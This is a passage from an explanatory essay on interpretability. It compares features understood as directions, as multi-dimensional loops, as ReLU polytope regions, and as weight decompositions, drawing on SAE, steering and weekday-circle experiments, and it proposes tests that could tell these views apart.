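v(θ) = cos θ u₁ + sin θ u₂

and search for an image that maximises ⟨φ(x), v(θ)⟩. Repeating this for angles from 0 to 360 degrees gives images for the whole circle. For a loop that winds through more dimensions, the target at each step is the measured vector m(θ) instead.

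Moving along a circle differs from interpolating between two neurons, which follows a straight line. Suppose the two ends are opposite points on the circle, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The straight line between them is (1 − 2t, 0), with t running from 0 to 1, so the vector points the same way for the first half, is zero at the centre and then points the opposite way. The path along the upper half of the circle passes through (0, 1) and all the other intermediate directions that the straight line misses.

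Fel and colleagues apply the idea to a block in DINOv3 that responds to cabbages and cauliflowers. They plot the block's outputs for real image patches, choose points along paths through this cloud of outputs, and use MACO to make an image for each point. The images change gradually from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. The researchers also show real patches from the same parts of the cloud next to these images, which is a sensible check because it ties the artificial images to real inputs.

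This series has no reported measurements, however. A stronger version would measure each finished image's position in the block to check whether the search reached its target. It would also start each search separately, without shared parameters.

They also made series of images by steering SDXL, a text-to-image model. They prompted it for a pretzel, fixed the pretzel block at values taken from real activations, and generated an image for each value. Similar values gave similar pretzels. This tests how the block directly affects the output, not just what activates it, but the evidence is again a set of examples.

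### Regions instead of directions

Blocks keep the idea that a layer adds up vectors. In a more radical proposal from 2022, Black and colleagues replace the vectors with regions. Engels and colleagues summarise this as interpreting a network through the polytopes (regions with flat faces) into which it divides its input space.

These regions come from ReLU. For all inputs that switch on the same set of neurons, a ReLU network is one linear function plus a constant. When a neuron switches on or off, the function changes. Suppose a is the amount of some direction and a later value is

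y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(a − 3)

Raising a from 1 to 2 raises y by 1, raising it from 4 to 5 raises y by 2, and raising it while it is below zero has no effect on y. One direction therefore has three different effects, depending on the region. Black and colleagues treat directions as potentially valid descriptions in places with few boundaries between these regions, since a direction's effect stays the same over a longer distance there.

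There are too many regions to interpret one by one, since 500 ReLU neurons can have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns of on and off. Researchers would have to group regions that behave alike, and the groups might resemble features again. Most current language models also use smooth activation functions, which have no exact boundaries between regions.

The seven spokes resemble this view in one respect, because the output is stable near each day and changes quickly in between. But Gupta and colleagues measured how fast the output changes, not where neurons switch on, and they acknowledge that researchers don't know what causes such stable areas.

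### Features of the weights

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that use only one layer's activations are likely to find features of the activations rather than features the model uses in its computations. This objection applies whether the methods look for directions, blocks or regions.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the example of a layer that represents coloured shapes by adding a vector for the colour (red, blue or green) to a vector for the shape (circle, triangle or square). Six directions describe all nine combinations, but a larger SAE might learn nine directions, one for each combination.

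Suppose two networks share this layer. In one, the next layer reads colours and shapes separately. In the other, the next layer has nine neurons, such as ReLU(red + circle − 1), which is active only if both are present. The activations in the shared layer are identical, so examining them alone cannot show whether the model uses six features or nine. A comment under the post likewise argues that structure in the activations need not matter to the model. The comment also concedes that this argument is not conclusive, which is why the post's title includes "may".

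Parameter decomposition looks for the units in the weights. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices,

W = P₁ + P₂ + …

and tries to find parts such that only a few are enough to reproduce the network's output for any one input. In the example, the weights that read "red" would form one part in the first network, while the second would have a part for each combination. This addresses the question directly, but there is much more to decompose. A single matrix that turns 768 activations into 3,072 has about 2.4 million weights. The answer also depends on what counts as simple and which inputs we use, much as an SAE's answer depends on its penalty and its data.

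Some knowledge may not correspond to any explicit feature, even in the weights. The LessWrong essay borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with chess. A network that moves knights legally need not contain an explicit feature for how knights move, which it looks up and applies. Many small calculations could together produce legal moves without any of them representing the rule. Conversely, a counter that tracks how often the network has repeated a step might have a clean direction but match nothing in the input, so the images or texts that activate it most would be a poor way to identify it.

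A feature spread over several layers is less of a problem for the vector view. If we join the activations of three layers into one long vector, a feature with a different direction in each layer becomes a single direction in the larger space. Crosscoders, which Barez and colleagues include in their survey, are dictionaries that cover several layers in this way.

### Directions as local approximations

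If a feature is a loop, a direction can still describe any single point on it. Olah compares a multi-dimensional feature to a continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. A probe for Tuesday needs only Tuesday's direction, whether or not the other days lie on a circle with it. Much of the evidence from probes and steering therefore remains valid, although none of the infinitely many directions on a continuous loop is special.

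Small movements along a curve are also nearly straight. On a circle of radius 1, starting at (1, 0), replacing a 5-degree turn with a straight step gives an error of about 0.004, but for a 45-degree turn the error is about 0.30. So a direction that works well for weak steering may fail for strong steering, even without a boundary between regions.

The LessWrong essay's author later wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong", but still sees SAEs as useful for exploring a model. That seems fair if the directions are approximations. It gives less support to plans for checking a model's safety by listing all its features, since a list of approximate directions could keep growing without ever being complete.

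### Tests that could separate the views

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary can help test whether a property consists of a fixed number of separate directions or a continuous loop. If the directions are separate, the number of features devoted to the property should eventually settle, whereas a loop should keep being divided into thinner slices. According to the essay, there was no known evidence that SAEs settle on a final set of features, even in toy models. Continued splitting alone is not decisive, because an SAE can also split a genuine one-dimensional feature, so researchers should also check whether the new directions fill a smooth curve.

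The weekday experiments suggest a continuity test that would also work for curves. Researchers could move activations around the curve loop in GoogLeNet and measure whether later layers respond gradually or in steps. They could compare this with moving straight across the loop, which should do worse if the network uses the loop's shape. To test the polytope view, they could record where neurons switch on or off along the same path and check whether the output changes suddenly at those points.

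Blocks and single directions both depend on addition, so it needs its own test. Gupta and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered, with a typical distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius. When they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of all seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23. Most of the context's effect was therefore the same for every day, as it should be if the model adds the day to the context.

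Changing the weights settles whether the network represents the coloured shapes by colour or by combinations of colour and shape. Suppose someone removes the weights that supposedly detect red. If the network's responses to red circles, red triangles and red squares all change, it uses colour as a feature. If only its response to red circles changes, the feature is the combination of red and circle, even though the activations look the same in both cases.
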